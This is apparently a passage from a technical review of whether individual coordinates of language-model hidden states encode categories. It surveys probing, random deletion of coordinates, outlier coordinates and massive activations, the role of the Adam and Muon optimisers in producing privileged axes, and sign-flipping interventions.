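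They compared the final layer of a multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector, in 36 languages. They scored each set of coordinates by the share of the uncertainty about a property that it removed. Two coordinates of fastText removed 31% on average, about twice as much as two of BERT. With 50 coordinates, the difference fell to about 5 percentage points. On average, about 10 coordinates of fastText and 35 of BERT gave most of what the probe could extract from each.

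These numbers depend partly on the probe, since the Gaussian probe scores coordinates too low when they don't follow a bell curve. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) replaces the Gaussians with one probe that shares its parameters across all subsets of coordinates. This probe generally outperformed the weight-based ranking. The results also confirmed the weakness of the Gaussian probe, whose estimate of the information sometimes falls when a coordinate is added, even though the true amount cannot fall.

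Arbitrary axes can also appear to concentrate information in 35 of 768 coordinates. If the average difference between past-tense and present-tense verbs points in a random direction, its 35 largest coordinates by absolute value will contain about 26% of its squared length. With equal, independent noise in each coordinate, those 35 keep about half of the separation that all 768 provide. If the full vector separated the two groups by 6 standard deviations, the best 35 coordinates would separate them by about 3.1, which is an AUC of 0.985. Only a rotation control could show that BERT's own axes concentrate the information.

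*Few Dimensions are Enough* (2025) reports a more extreme result for versions of BERT fine-tuned on particular tasks. For all but two of the tasks, a pair of coordinates chosen on validation data did about as well on the test data as the full vector. But fine-tuning trains the final hidden state to predict one label, so hidden states may come to differ mainly by label, and many coordinates would then carry the label whichever axes were used. The result is therefore weak evidence about a model trained only to predict text.

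### Reading inflection, topic and genre from the whole vector

In modern models, probes on the full hidden state easily find many categories. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained linear probes at every layer of 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B. The probes identified the inflection of English words, such as plural or past tense, with roughly 90% accuracy or more at almost every depth. Accuracy was 40 to 60 percentage points lower when each word form had a random label, so memorising words can't explain most of the result.

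The same control gave a very different result for lexemes, the base forms that group "walk" with "walked". Probes identified lexemes with 80 to 100% accuracy in early layers, but did about as well with random labels. The hidden states contained clear information about which word was present, and that was enough for either task.

Topics are even easier to separate. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* tested whether a flat boundary could perfectly separate abstracts from different scientific fields, using the last token's hidden state at every layer of 11 models. The six fields gave 15 pairs to compare. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, every pair was perfectly separable. The smallest GPT-2 had no perfectly separable pair, but its best layer still averaged 96.7% accuracy. Separability mostly increased with depth.

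With enough coordinates, a flat boundary can separate texts however they are labelled. For random labels, this usually becomes impossible once there are more than about twice as many texts as coordinates, or about 8,200 texts for Llama 3.1 8B. Each pair of fields had more than 31,000 abstracts, so the perfect separation reflects real differences between the fields. The test shows only whether a boundary exists for the collected abstracts, not how accurate it would be on new ones.

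Hiding rare words had little effect on most pairs until the researchers had also hidden many fairly common ones. The exception was computer science and electrical engineering, which stopped being separable after light masking. A further test showed that quite a small difference in the text can produce perfect separation. The researchers added one sentence of about 15 tokens asking the model to think step by step, and this made the hidden states separable from those for the same questions without the sentence.

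Genre is harder to classify in texts from the open web. Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on average activations from each layer of Mistral-7B. One dataset contained passages written by a version of Mistral in five categories, including code, narrative and instructions. The other was CORE, a collection of web texts that they grouped into eight categories, such as news, opinion and personal blogs. They measured performance with the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false assignments and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The best score was 0.98 for the generated passages and 0.71 for CORE.

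Classifiers trained on a copy of Mistral with random weights did worse on both datasets, so Mistral's training had made genre easier to detect. The drop from 0.98 on the generated dataset to 0.71 on CORE suggests that the generated passages were unusually distinct. CORE also has more categories, and an opinion piece can closely resemble a personal blog. Plotting coordinates would probably produce many clean-looking streams on the generated dataset and far fewer on CORE, even though the model is the same.

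### Deleting coordinates at random

These classifiers can use any coordinates they like, so their success doesn't depend on a particular one. Deleting coordinates at random tests how much the particular ones matter. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, did this with six text encoders, which are models trained to summarise a whole text in one vector. They deleted a random half of the coordinates, ten times for each encoder, and measured performance on 12 classification and 14 retrieval datasets. (For the largest encoder, they used a smaller retrieval benchmark.)

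The encoders kept between 95.4% and 98.2% of their average classification performance. For retrieval (finding the documents that match a query), five of the six kept at least 94.6%. The sixth, Contriever, kept 87.3%, so the paper's summary of a loss below 10% doesn't hold for every encoder.

The ten runs of random deletions gave only slightly different results. If an encoder stored something essential in one coordinate, about half of the deletions would have removed it, and the results would have varied widely. On the whole, the coordinates appear to be interchangeable, although an average over many datasets could hide a coordinate that mattered for only one dataset.

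We should expect this if information is spread over arbitrary axes. Text encoders usually compare two texts by the cosine between their vectors. For unrelated vectors spread evenly over 1,024 coordinates, deleting a random half of the coordinates changes the cosine by about 1/√1,024, or 0.03. That change is too small to make a sports report look similar to a recipe, but it is large enough to reverse the ranking of two documents that match a query almost equally well.

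It also fits the finding that retrieval declines first. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), two large encoders lost very little classification performance with only 8 coordinates, about 0.2% of the total, while retrieval got steadily worse as coordinates were removed. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) combines fewer dimensions with coarser rounding and also finds that retrieval declines before classification. For one encoder, classification barely changed down to 256 dimensions, but retrieval had already declined at 1,024. Eight coordinates may be enough for classification because the texts in those tasks differ in only a few major ways.

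Takeshita and colleagues suggest another reason why random deletion lowers performance only slightly: it removes harmful coordinates along with useful ones. They deleted one coordinate at a time and found that many deletions improved performance. In the encoder E5-large, 430 of the 1,024 coordinates were "degrading" in this sense on the classification tasks.

However, the individual effects were extremely small. All the scores for E5-large were between about 0.7140 and 0.7146, and differences that small could easily come from the particular test texts. The researchers note that some coordinates were degrading on several datasets, including more than 20% of one encoder's coordinates on five of 13 datasets. But if each coordinate had a 40% chance of being degrading on each dataset, independently of the others, about 22% would be degrading on exactly five. Showing that a coordinate is really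 harmful would require identifying it on some datasets and deleting it on others.

Ordinary language models tolerate deletion less well. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) reports that vectors from Qwen2.5-0.5B did worse as text embeddings after a random half of their coordinates was deleted. Takeshita and colleagues also removed either the first or the last half of the final hidden state in two larger models, along with the matching part of the matrix that turns that state into scores for the next token.

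| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, full | Llama, either half removed | Qwen 2.5 7B, full | Qwen, either half removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 68.1% | 58.0%, 58.6% | 71.8% | 70.9%, 70.9% |
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) | 51.87 | 50.07, 50.07 | 50.12 | 50.07, 50.07 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 76.4% | 0.9%, 1.4% | 76.6% | 4.5%, 1.1% |

The almost unchanged SQuAD scores are misleading. In the standard test set, 50.07% of the questions have no answer in the passage, so a model can score exactly 50.07 by never giving an answer. The MMLU results are more informative, because guessing among four options would score only 25%.

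On GSM8K, unlike MMLU, the model has to write out a solution, and each token it writes affects the ones that follow. If a solution has 100 tokens and the damaged model gets each one right 97% of the time, it completes only about 5% of the solutions without an error. Half of the final coordinates can therefore be enough to choose between four answers but far too few to write a correct solution. Removing either half had much the same effect, so the failure on GSM8K also gives no evidence of a few special coordinates.

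## Coordinates that stand out, and how training produces them

Most coordinates look alike, but a few differ so clearly that randomly chosen axes would be very unlikely to produce them. The unusual coordinates that researchers have interpreted usually track something every text has, such as position or word frequency, rather than a topic. Training experiments explain much of how these coordinates arise. The main suspected cause is the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

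### Position and frequency in GPT-2

The hidden state of GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates. Its starting value for each token is the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token itself and one for its position in the text. The position vectors are close to zero except in one group of coordinates, where each coordinate's value rises and falls along the text a little like a sine wave. The token vectors mostly vary less in these coordinates than in the others, and their averages are further from zero.

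A random rotation would spread the position signal over all 768 coordinates, so in this respect GPT-2's own axes aren't arbitrary. But position coordinates can be mistaken for category streams. If the code samples are 400 tokens long and the recipes 150, their last tokens are at different positions, and a position coordinate can separate the two groups perfectly whatever the texts contain. Llama models apply position inside attention instead of adding position vectors to the hidden state, so they don't start with such a group of coordinates. Their layers could still write position information to the residual stream.

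Coordinate 138 has hardly any position signal. In the token vectors, its value is higher for tokens that are more common in web text. The exceptions include fragments of curly quotation marks and the names of dragons in a mobile game, whose frequency in GPT-2's training data may differ from their frequency in the public copy used for the comparison. In many layers, the normalisation before the MLP multiplies coordinate 138 by an unusually large gain, which suggests that the MLPs use it. One guess is that it holds a default prediction, in which each token's probability matches its overall frequency. We can't confirm this from the weights alone. Vector length also carries information about frequency, since common tokens tend to have shorter vectors.

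### Outlier coordinates and massive activations

In 2021, two groups reported that a few coordinates dominate the hidden states of pretrained language models. Kovaleva and colleagues called them outliers, and Timkey and van Schijndel called them rogue dimensions. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, summarise the second group's view that these coordinates contribute little to the model's decisions and that removing them brings the model's similarity scores closer to human judgements. A single outlier can distort similarity. If two vectors both have a value of 100 in the same coordinate and unrelated values of about 1 in magnitude in the other 4,095, their cosine similarity is about 0.71.

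Dettmers and colleagues drew more attention to outliers in 2022 because these make large models hard to quantize. Some were up to 20 times as large as any other coordinate. In 2024, Sun and colleagues described massive activations. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these from ordinary outlier coordinates, which are large on most inputs. Massive activations occur only at certain positions or tokens, such as punctuation marks. They can be 1,000 times the average value and are most prominent in the middle layers, and a model usually has no more than four.

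Studies also define outlier coordinates differently, and the definition affects whether the coordinates that meet it could carry a category. Rudman and colleagues require a variance at least five times the average. Macocco and colleagues require a median among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. A coordinate that equals 100 for every text easily meets the second definition but can't separate texts, because it never changes.

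### Outliers that favour common words

Macocco and colleagues looked for outlier coordinates in the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They ran 50,000 Wikipedia passages through each model and recorded the hidden state from which the model predicts the next token. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers among several thousand coordinates.

In most of the models, the outliers make common words more likely. In the final matrix, which scores the possible next tokens, each coordinate has a weight for every token. For most coordinates, these weights have little to do with how common the token is. For many of the outliers, they correlate with frequency. In Pythia-12B, the 36 outliers together add about as much to the scores of their favoured tokens, which include "the" and "a", as the other 5,084 coordinates do. The outliers in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B don't work this way,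 because their contributions to the scores roughly cancel. (Removing the outliers also lowers accuracy by several percentage points or more in six of the eight models.)

These coordinates could easily separate categories without representing them. If the recipe texts stop mid-sentence and the code texts stop after an opening bracket, the next token will often be a common one such as "the" in the recipes but usually not in the code. A coordinate that tracks how common the next token is would then differ between code and recipes, but the difference would disappear if the texts ended elsewhere. Such a coordinate would also make a poor stream, because most last-layer outliers aren't outliers in earlier layers.

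### Coordinates that stand out in nearly every layer

In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) surveyed the attention weights of 11 models, from BERT to Llama 3, and found better candidates for coordinates with a lasting role. In each attention layer, the query, key and value matrices read from the residual stream and the output matrix writes to it, so each coordinate corresponds to one column of each reading matrix and one row of the output matrix. The researchers flagged a coordinate if the norm of its column or row was more than four standard deviations above the average for that matrix, and called it persistent if this happened in at least three layers.

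In LLaMA-1 7B, coordinate 3840 stands out in the output matrices of all 32 layers, as does coordinate 1512 in LLaMA-2 7B. In Llama 3 8B, coordinate 4055 stands out in the output matrices of 30 of the 32 layers. Coordinate 2533 stands out in every query matrix of LLaMA-2. Of the 4,096 coordinates in each model, 54 in LLaMA-2 and 164 in Llama 3 are persistent in at least one type of matrix.

If the row lengths followed a bell curve and the layers were independent, the chance of even one of the 4,096 coordinates being persistent in the output matrices would be less than one in a million, so luck can't explain the persistent ones. The original axes are special here too, because a random rotation of the model would even out the lengths by making each new row a mixture of all the old ones.

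Dewage and colleagues suggest that these coordinates are channels through which layers communicate, but they measured only weights. A long row in the output matrix means attention can add a lot to a coordinate. It could add nearly the same amount for every text, in which case the coordinate would carry no information about categories. The long columns are even harder to interpret, because a reading matrix can have large weights for a coordinate just to offset a small normalisation gain. To find out whether coordinate 3840 carries a topic, someone would have to record its values on labelled texts and repeat the search with rotated axes.

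### One coordinate for a fine-tuned task

The clearest case of an outlier coordinate that encodes a category comes from models fine-tuned on that category. Rudman and colleagues fine-tuned eight small models on five binary tasks, then classified texts by whether the value of the coordinate with the largest variance was above or below a threshold.

| Model | Film reviews, full model | Film reviews, one coordinate | Questions, full model | Questions, one coordinate |
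| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 91.7% | 87.8% | 85.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 94.5% | 92.2% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| BERT | 91.9% | 77.6% | 90.1% | 69.7% |
| RoBERTa | 94.4% | 63.9% | 92.8% | 59.7% |

The film-review task is to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and the question task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. For GPT-2, the researchers chose the coordinate by its variance, without using the labels, and tested the threshold on new texts, so a lucky choice of coordinate can't explain the good results. Even in BERT, the coordinate with the fifth-largest variance was almost as accurate on the question task as the full model.

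GPT-2's own axes are probably better than rotated ones in this case, though Rudman and colleagues didn't test this. The largest outlier coordinate has a variance of about 3,500. After a random rotation, the largest share of that variance in any of the 768 new coordinates would typically be only about 1.5%. The three largest outliers were the same before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning seems to have put the label into coordinates that were already large, perhaps because a small change to a weight has a large effect when the weight multiplies a large value.

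But as with other fine-tuned models, this is weak evidence about models trained only to predict text. None of the studies of pretrained models described here found an outlier coordinate that tracks a topic, but most of them didn't look for one, so one may still exist.

### How an outlier can pass for a category stream

Suppose a coordinate is about 40 when the last token is a full stop and about 5 otherwise. If 90% of recipe texts but only 20% of code texts end in a full stop, the coordinate separates recipes from code with an AUC of 0.85. When only texts ending in a full stop are compared, its AUC is 0.5.

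Averaging over tokens doesn't always help. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-2 model with 1.4 billion parameters. Its largest value at the first token, averaged over layers, was about 57,000. If a coordinate is only 4,000 at the first token and close to zero at the rest, its average is about 40 in a text of 100 tokens and about 10 in a text of 400. The average measures the text's length, so it would perfectly separate short recipes from long programs. Leaving out the first token before averaging removes this effect.

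Outliers can also rank highly because of their scale. Suppose coordinates are ranked by the raw difference between category averages, with 50 texts per group. An outlier that is unrelated to the categories but has a standard deviation of 50 will typically show a difference of about 10 by chance. An ordinary coordinate with a standard deviation of 1 and a real difference of 1.5 would rank far below it, even though it separates the categories with an AUC of 0.86.

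Standardising each coordinate (subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation) solves the scale problem. The outlier's chance difference becomes 0.2, and the ordinary coordinate's real difference stays at 1.5. Standardising also stops a few outliers from dominating cosines between texts. But it doesn't change any coordinate's AUC, so the full-stop coordinate would still look like a recipe stream. Finding out what it tracks would require texts with matched endings, lengths and word frequencies.

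### Measuring special axes with kurtosis

To find out why some axes are special, Elhage and colleagues needed a measure that didn't depend on what any coordinate represents. They took the hidden state of one token, treated its d values as a sample, and computed the kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of (x − mean)⁴ / [average of (x − mean)²]².

They then averaged the kurtosis over many tokens. If the axes are arbitrary, the average should be about 3, the kurtosis of a bell curve. Some papers subtract 3 and report the "excess kurtosis", which is 0 for a bell curve.

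Kurtosis is extremely sensitive to outliers because it raises values to the fourth power. If 1,279 coordinates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and one more has a value of 20, the kurtosis is about 74. A coordinate that was always 2 for code and −2 for other text would identify code perfectly but change the kurtosis by less than 0.01. So neither a kurtosis near 3 nor one of 1,000 shows whether a code coordinate exists.

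Elhage and colleagues studied a model with 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of these coordinates had a value above 6 or below −6 somewhere in a sample of about 131,000 tokens. The researchers tested two possible causes besides the optimiser.

The first was layer normalisation. They trained a model whose normalisation did not subtract the mean and used a single gain for all coordinates. This model's values were, if anything, slightly more extreme.

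The second possible cause was numerical precision. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding a small number to a large one loses some of the small one's digits. A model might therefore do better to keep large and small features in separate coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. The model rotated each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, and reversed the rotation on each layer's input. Apart from rounding, this is the same model with its residual stream in different axes. If rounding in the residual stream caused the outliers, they should have appeared in the stream's axes. Instead, the kurtosis there was almost exactly 3, and the outliers appeared in the axes that the layers' weights use.

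Another model had a different random rotation at every point where a layer read from or wrote to the stream. It learned as well as the original but had almost no outliers, even in the axes of individual layers. So outliers seem to arise when many layers share the same axes and keep adding to the same coordinates. That left the Adam optimiser as the most likely remaining cause, though Elhage and colleagues did not consider the question settled.

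### Why Adam depends on the axes

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, m for its gradient and v for its squared gradient. Ignoring some small corrections, it changes the weight by

−(learning rate) × m / (√v + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On the first step, m/√v is just the sign of the gradient, so every weight moves by the same amount.

If two weights have gradient (3, 1), Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1), leaving out the minus sign. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (2.83, −1.41), and Adam's step becomes proportional to (1, −1). In the original axes, this step is (1.41, 0), so Adam changes only the first weight. Gradient descent moves along (3, 1) in both cases. Rotating the hidden states mixes the weights that write to different coordinates in the same way.

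Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, worked out that gradient descent respects rotations, with or without momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps. Muon and Shampoo also respect rotations, but Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor don't. Muon treats the gradient of a whole weight matrix as a product UΣVᵀ, where U and Vᵀ are rotations and Σ only stretches, and it steps along UVᵀ. If a rotation Q turns the gradient into QUΣVᵀ, the step becomes QUVᵀ, which is the old step rotated by Q. Adam also respects rotations if all weights share a single v, so the symmetry is broken by scaling each weight separately rather than by adaptive scaling itself.

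Singh also tested this inside attention heads, where the queries and keys have their own rotation symmetry. Two copies of a transformer initially computed exactly the same function, but with their queries and keys expressed in different axes. Under Adam, the copies differed after the first step. By the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%, relative to the size of the matrices. Under gradient descent, the copies differed only by rounding errors.

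One plausible reason that training produces a few huge coordinates is that Adam amplifies weak but consistent gradients. A weight with a steady gradient of 0.001 moves as fast as one with a steady gradient of 1. Gradients that keep changing sign produce smaller steps, because they mostly cancel in Adam's average of the gradient (m) but not in its average of the squared gradient (v). If one coordinate has a slightly more consistent effect on predictions than the others, all the weights that write to it can grow together at the full learning rate. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) gives this explanation some support. Raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴, which makes Adam's steps more nearly proportional to the gradient, reduced the growth in kurtosis. Lowering the learning rate also reduced it.

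### Training the same model with different optimisers

Elhage and colleagues had suspected Adam after ruling out other causes. Caples and Neuhaus (2024) tested this in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*. They trained a transformer with 12 million parameters on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent and momentum. With Adam, the excess kurtosis rose above 100. With gradient descent, it stayed near 0 throughout, although the model needed about 16 times as many training steps to predict the text equally well.

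That comparison used one tiny architecture, whereas Kaul and colleagues tried more optimisers on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. They also introduced OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient with a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's rule, and rotates the step back. OrthoAdam still depends on axes, but those axes are random and differ between weight matrices. Similarly, Elhage and colleagues had a model with a different rotation at every layer.

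| Optimiser | Normalisation gains | Attention | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adam | one shared | modified | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | one shared | modified | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | one shared | modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent | one shared | modified | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | one shared | modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | one per coordinate | modified | 380.9 | 26.7 |
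| OrthoAdam | one shared | standard | 323.0 | 27.3 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Both gradient descent models trained eight times as long as the others.

The last two rows show that changing the optimiser isn't enough to prevent outliers, which came back even under OrthoAdam when each coordinate had a separate gain. This is consistent with Elhage and colleagues, who removed the separate gains but kept Adam and still found outliers. Apparently, either Adam or the separate gains can produce outliers without the other.

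The modified attention mainly affects the first token. In standard attention, each head has to distribute a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can see, even when none is relevant. Heads often put most of it on the first token. Kaul and colleagues added 1 to the denominator of the formula for these weights, which lets a head give almost no weight to any token. In longer training runs with a model of the same size, they measured kurtosis separately for the first token and the rest. Changing only the attention reduced kurtosis from 515 to 175 at the first token but left it at about 140 elsewhere. Changing only the optimiser reduced it from 142 to 20 elsewhere but only from 515 to 446 at the first token. The huge values at the first token and the outliers at all tokens therefore seem to have largely separate causes.

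Kaul and colleagues suspected that outlier coordinates are meaningless by-products of the optimiser, and *S2D* (2026) similarly argues that their extreme size serves no necessary function. Macocco and colleagues, however, found that they help predict common words. Both views can be right. Outliers aren't necessary, since models without them predict text about as well, but a model may well come to use a large coordinate once training has produced it.

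Adam may still benefit from particular axes. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of all the parameters. Elhage and colleagues saw no such loss when they rotated only the residual stream, so the axes that help Adam may be mostly elsewhere, for example among the MLP neurons.

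### How a starting value can select the coordinate

The optimiser may explain why an axis becomes special, but not which one. In one GPT-2-sized model with 768 coordinates, which coordinate became special can be traced to a single random number.

Before training, every token's embedding was random. The token for "the", with the space before it, happened to have −3.72 at coordinate 275, the most extreme of its 768 values. About 3.4% of tokens in the training text are "the", so this value alone moved the coordinate's average over the text by about −0.12. The other tokens brought the average to −0.22, one of the furthest from zero among the coordinates.

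The first training step lowered the output weights at coordinate 275 for tokens that often follow "the" and raised them for most other tokens. It lowered the weights of about 9,000 of the 50,000 tokens, but these included many of the most common. The MLPs began to learn on the second step. Pushing coordinate 275 further down now made common tokens more likely, and the MLPs did this for 98% of inputs. This made the coordinate's values more uniformly negative, which strengthened the same effect on the next step.

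After 600 training steps, coordinate 275 acted as a measure of uncertainty. The more negative it was, the closer the model's prediction came to the overall token frequencies, and an MLP neuron that detected something specific could raise it again. Two other coordinates also contributed, with coordinate 360 favouring tokens that begin a document and coordinate 573 favouring tokens that continue a word. The model had no output biases, which could have learned the frequencies directly.

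With another random start, a different coordinate would presumably have taken this role, so an index found in one model has no particular meaning in another. But the starting value doesn't explain everything, because coordinate 275 had less than 2% of the squared length of the starting vector for "the". An optimiser whose updates don't depend on the choice of axes should have amplified a direction spread over many coordinates, unless something else favoured the axes. The process settled mainly on three coordinates, which suggests that some part of the training depended on the axes.

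Initialisation can also select an axis, even when the optimiser favours none. In a two-coordinate toy model trained with gradient descent to predict digits, information about the digits' frequencies normally spread over both coordinates. When the first coordinate started at 10 for every digit, almost all of what the model learned about frequency went into that coordinate. The symmetry was broken before training began, because the starting values were not equally likely in every orientation.

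Frequency is probably easier to concentrate in one coordinate than a topic such as code. Frequency affects predictions for nearly every token, so it pushes that coordinate consistently throughout training. Code matters only in some texts, and its implications for the next token vary widely.

### Muon and newer models

In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that whether training with Muon instead of Adam prevents outliers depends on the rest of the model. They trained six versions of a Llama-style model with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens.

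| Optimiser | Other changes | Excess kurtosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adam | none | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | none | 1,575.12 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | extra embedding matrix | 703.23 |
| Muon throughout | none | 361.35 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | one shared gain | 66.69 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | one shared gain and extra embedding matrix | 0.04 |

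Models trained with Muon often use Adam for the embeddings, because this takes less computation and tends to train better. In this experiment, that combination alone barely reduced the outliers. The last version added a learned matrix that can mix the coordinates of the embeddings before they enter the residual stream, and replaced the separate gains with a single one. It predicted text slightly better than the Adam model and remained free of outliers when Park and colleagues extended training to a trillion tokens.

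Unlike Kaul and colleagues, Park and colleagues didn't have to change the attention formula. Heads in their final model still concentrate on the first token, but without massive activations. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell why only Kaul and colleagues needed the change. Both groups consider separate gains a problem, so a newer model that keeps those gains may well have outlier coordinates even if its developers used Muon.

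Switching to Muon only for fine-tuning has less effect. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), models fine-tuned with Muon had lower activation kurtosis than models fine-tuned with Adam on four of eight tasks, slightly higher on two, and about the same on two. This fits Rudman and colleagues' finding that outliers from pretraining persist through fine-tuning.

All these experiments measure the size of coordinates, but a category could line up with a coordinate without making it large. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that features found by sparse autoencoders line up with the outlier coordinates, but they give no details. A more direct test would use the models of Park and colleagues, who trained both an Adam version and an outlier-free version on a trillion tokens. One could search both models for the coordinates that best separate code, news and recipes, standardise them, and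 repeat the search after random rotations. If Adam gives categories their own coordinates, the original axes should separate the categories better than the rotated ones, and by a larger margin in the Adam model than in the outlier-free one.

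## Interventions: does the model use the coordinate?

A coordinate can separate code from other text at layers where it has no effect on the predictions. Suppose layer 5 of a 32-layer model adds 2 to a coordinate when the text is code, layer 6 uses the result, and no later layer puts any weight on that coordinate. Unless something cancels the 2, a plot shows a stream across the last 26 layers, even though none of them use it. To find out whether the model uses the coordinate, researchers have to change it while the model runs and see whether the output changes.

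### Ways to change a coordinate

Researchers can set a coordinate to zero, set it to its average over many texts, reverse its sign, or copy in its value from another text. These changes can differ greatly in size. For example, a coordinate might average 40 over many texts, with a value of 41 for a piece of code and 39 for a recipe. In the code text, zeroing the coordinate changes it by 41, reversing its sign by 82, using the average by 1, and copying the recipe's value by 2. The two large changes push the hidden state far outside its usual range, and the model might fail for that reason alone.

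Replacing a value with its average can do more damage than setting it to zero. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that image-recognition networks lost more accuracy when units were fixed at their averages than when they were fixed at zero. This is probably because units in those networks output zero whenever their input is negative, so zero is a normal value for them. Residual stream coordinates don't have a default value like this.

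Changing any part of the hidden state can affect the output, so the comparison should be a change of equal norm elsewhere in the hidden state. In *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026), removing a learned sentiment direction made sentiment harder to read in three language models, while removing random directions of matched norm did not.

### Flipping hundreds of signs

In the first version of the Amazon study, Nalagatla changed whole coalitions. A category's coalition is the set of coordinates whose signs each help to separate its words from the rest of the vocabulary. While the model generated text, Nalagatla gave every coordinate in the coalition the opposite of its expected sign but kept its magnitude, at all tokens in one late layer. Nalagatla then measured the average change in the scores, or logits, of the category's words. The study covers animals, numbers, colours, food and countries in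 four models.

| Model | Layer changed | Coalition, opposite signs | Coalition, expected signs | Random coordinates, flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 24 of 32 | −13.9 to −10.1 | −2.7 to +0.8 | −3.2 to 0.0 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 34 of 34 | −24.5 to −19.1 | +0.7 to +2.1 | −4.3 to −2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 24 of 32 | −7.2 to −1.9 | −1.6 to −0.2 | −3.9 to −1.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60 of 64 | −9.0 to +1.2 | −2.3 to +0.3 | −2.2 to 0.0 |

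Where the flip worked, it lowered the scores by about 5 to 24. If all other words kept their scores, a drop of 5 would divide a word's odds of coming next by about 150. The flip failed for animals in Mistral 7B and for countries in Qwen3-32B, where the scores rose slightly.

Nalagatla summarises the effect of random flips as approximately zero, but they lowered some scores by about 4. For countries in Mistral, the random flip had almost two thirds of the effect of the coalition. The random sets also match the coalitions only in the number of coordinates. According to Nalagatla, the coordinates in coalitions tend to have large magnitudes, and flipping a value of 3 changes the hidden state three times as much as flipping a value of 1. If three to one were the typical ratio in Gemma, and effects grew in proportion, random flips of equal size would lower the scores by about 10 on average, compared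 with 22 for the coalitions, which is still a clear difference but smaller than the one in the table.

The control with expected signs barely changes the hidden state, because most of these coordinates already have the expected sign, as Nalagatla notes elsewhere. It is therefore also weaker evidence than Nalagatla suggests that the sign is what matters, even though it uses the same coordinates and magnitudes.

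Nalagatla also tested whether the effect is specific to a category. Flipping another category's coalition appeared to damage the target category too, but coalitions share about 35% of their coordinates. Without the shared coordinates, the flip lowered the target's scores by only 0.02 to 3.5, about as much as a random flip. Nalagatla concludes that the effect is specific, but any coordinates that do general damage when flipped are probably among the shared ones this control excludes. A better test would flip only the coordinates unique to the animal coalition and check whether animal words lose more than other words.

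Nalagatla also did not repeat the flips in rotated axes. Coalitions for the same categories should still exist after a random rotation, and flipping those would probably lower the scores too.

In the revised study, Nalagatla and colleagues made one comparison in Gemma between equally large removals of coalitions and of sparse autoencoder features from the hidden state. They measured the gap between the accuracy lost by a probe for the matching topic and that lost by probes for other topics. Removing one coalition, which changed the hidden state by 0.4% of its length, produced no gap, while removing one autoencoder feature produced a gap of 1.6 percentage points. With 50 removed, the gap was 4.4 points for coalitions and 2.7 for autoencoder features. A probe's accuracy measures the information left in the hidden state and doesn't show whether the model uses it.

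### Why one coordinate has so little effect

In Nalagatla's experiment, flipping the sign of one coordinate or a small group had no effect. An effect appeared only beyond roughly 200 to 500 flipped coordinates and grew as more were flipped. Nalagatla's explanation is that the remaining coordinates outweigh a single flipped sign.

We should expect this if a category is spread over many coordinates. If flipping 1,000 of them lowers a word's score by 12, each one accounts for about 0.012 on average, which changes the word's odds by about 1%. At that rate, flipping 200 would lower the score by 2.4, which is roughly where the effect starts to stand out from that of random flips. The apparent threshold may therefore come from measurement noise rather than a sudden change in the model.

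Copying a value from another text has the same problem. In the earlier example, code and other text were 6 standard deviations apart along a random direction in a space of 4,096 coordinates. Replacing one typical coordinate in a code text with the value it has in a recipe removes, on average, only 0.02% of the squared distance between the two groups.

The effect of a flip also depends on the layer. In Qwen3-32B, flipping the coalition had no effect at layer 48 but worked at layer 60, although the signs identify categories about equally well at both layers (AUC 0.91 and 0.90). Nalagatla suggests that later layers rebuild the pattern from earlier context. But the flip covered every token, so attention after layer 48 could only read hidden states that already included the change. Any rebuilding would have had to rely on the coordinates that weren't flipped.

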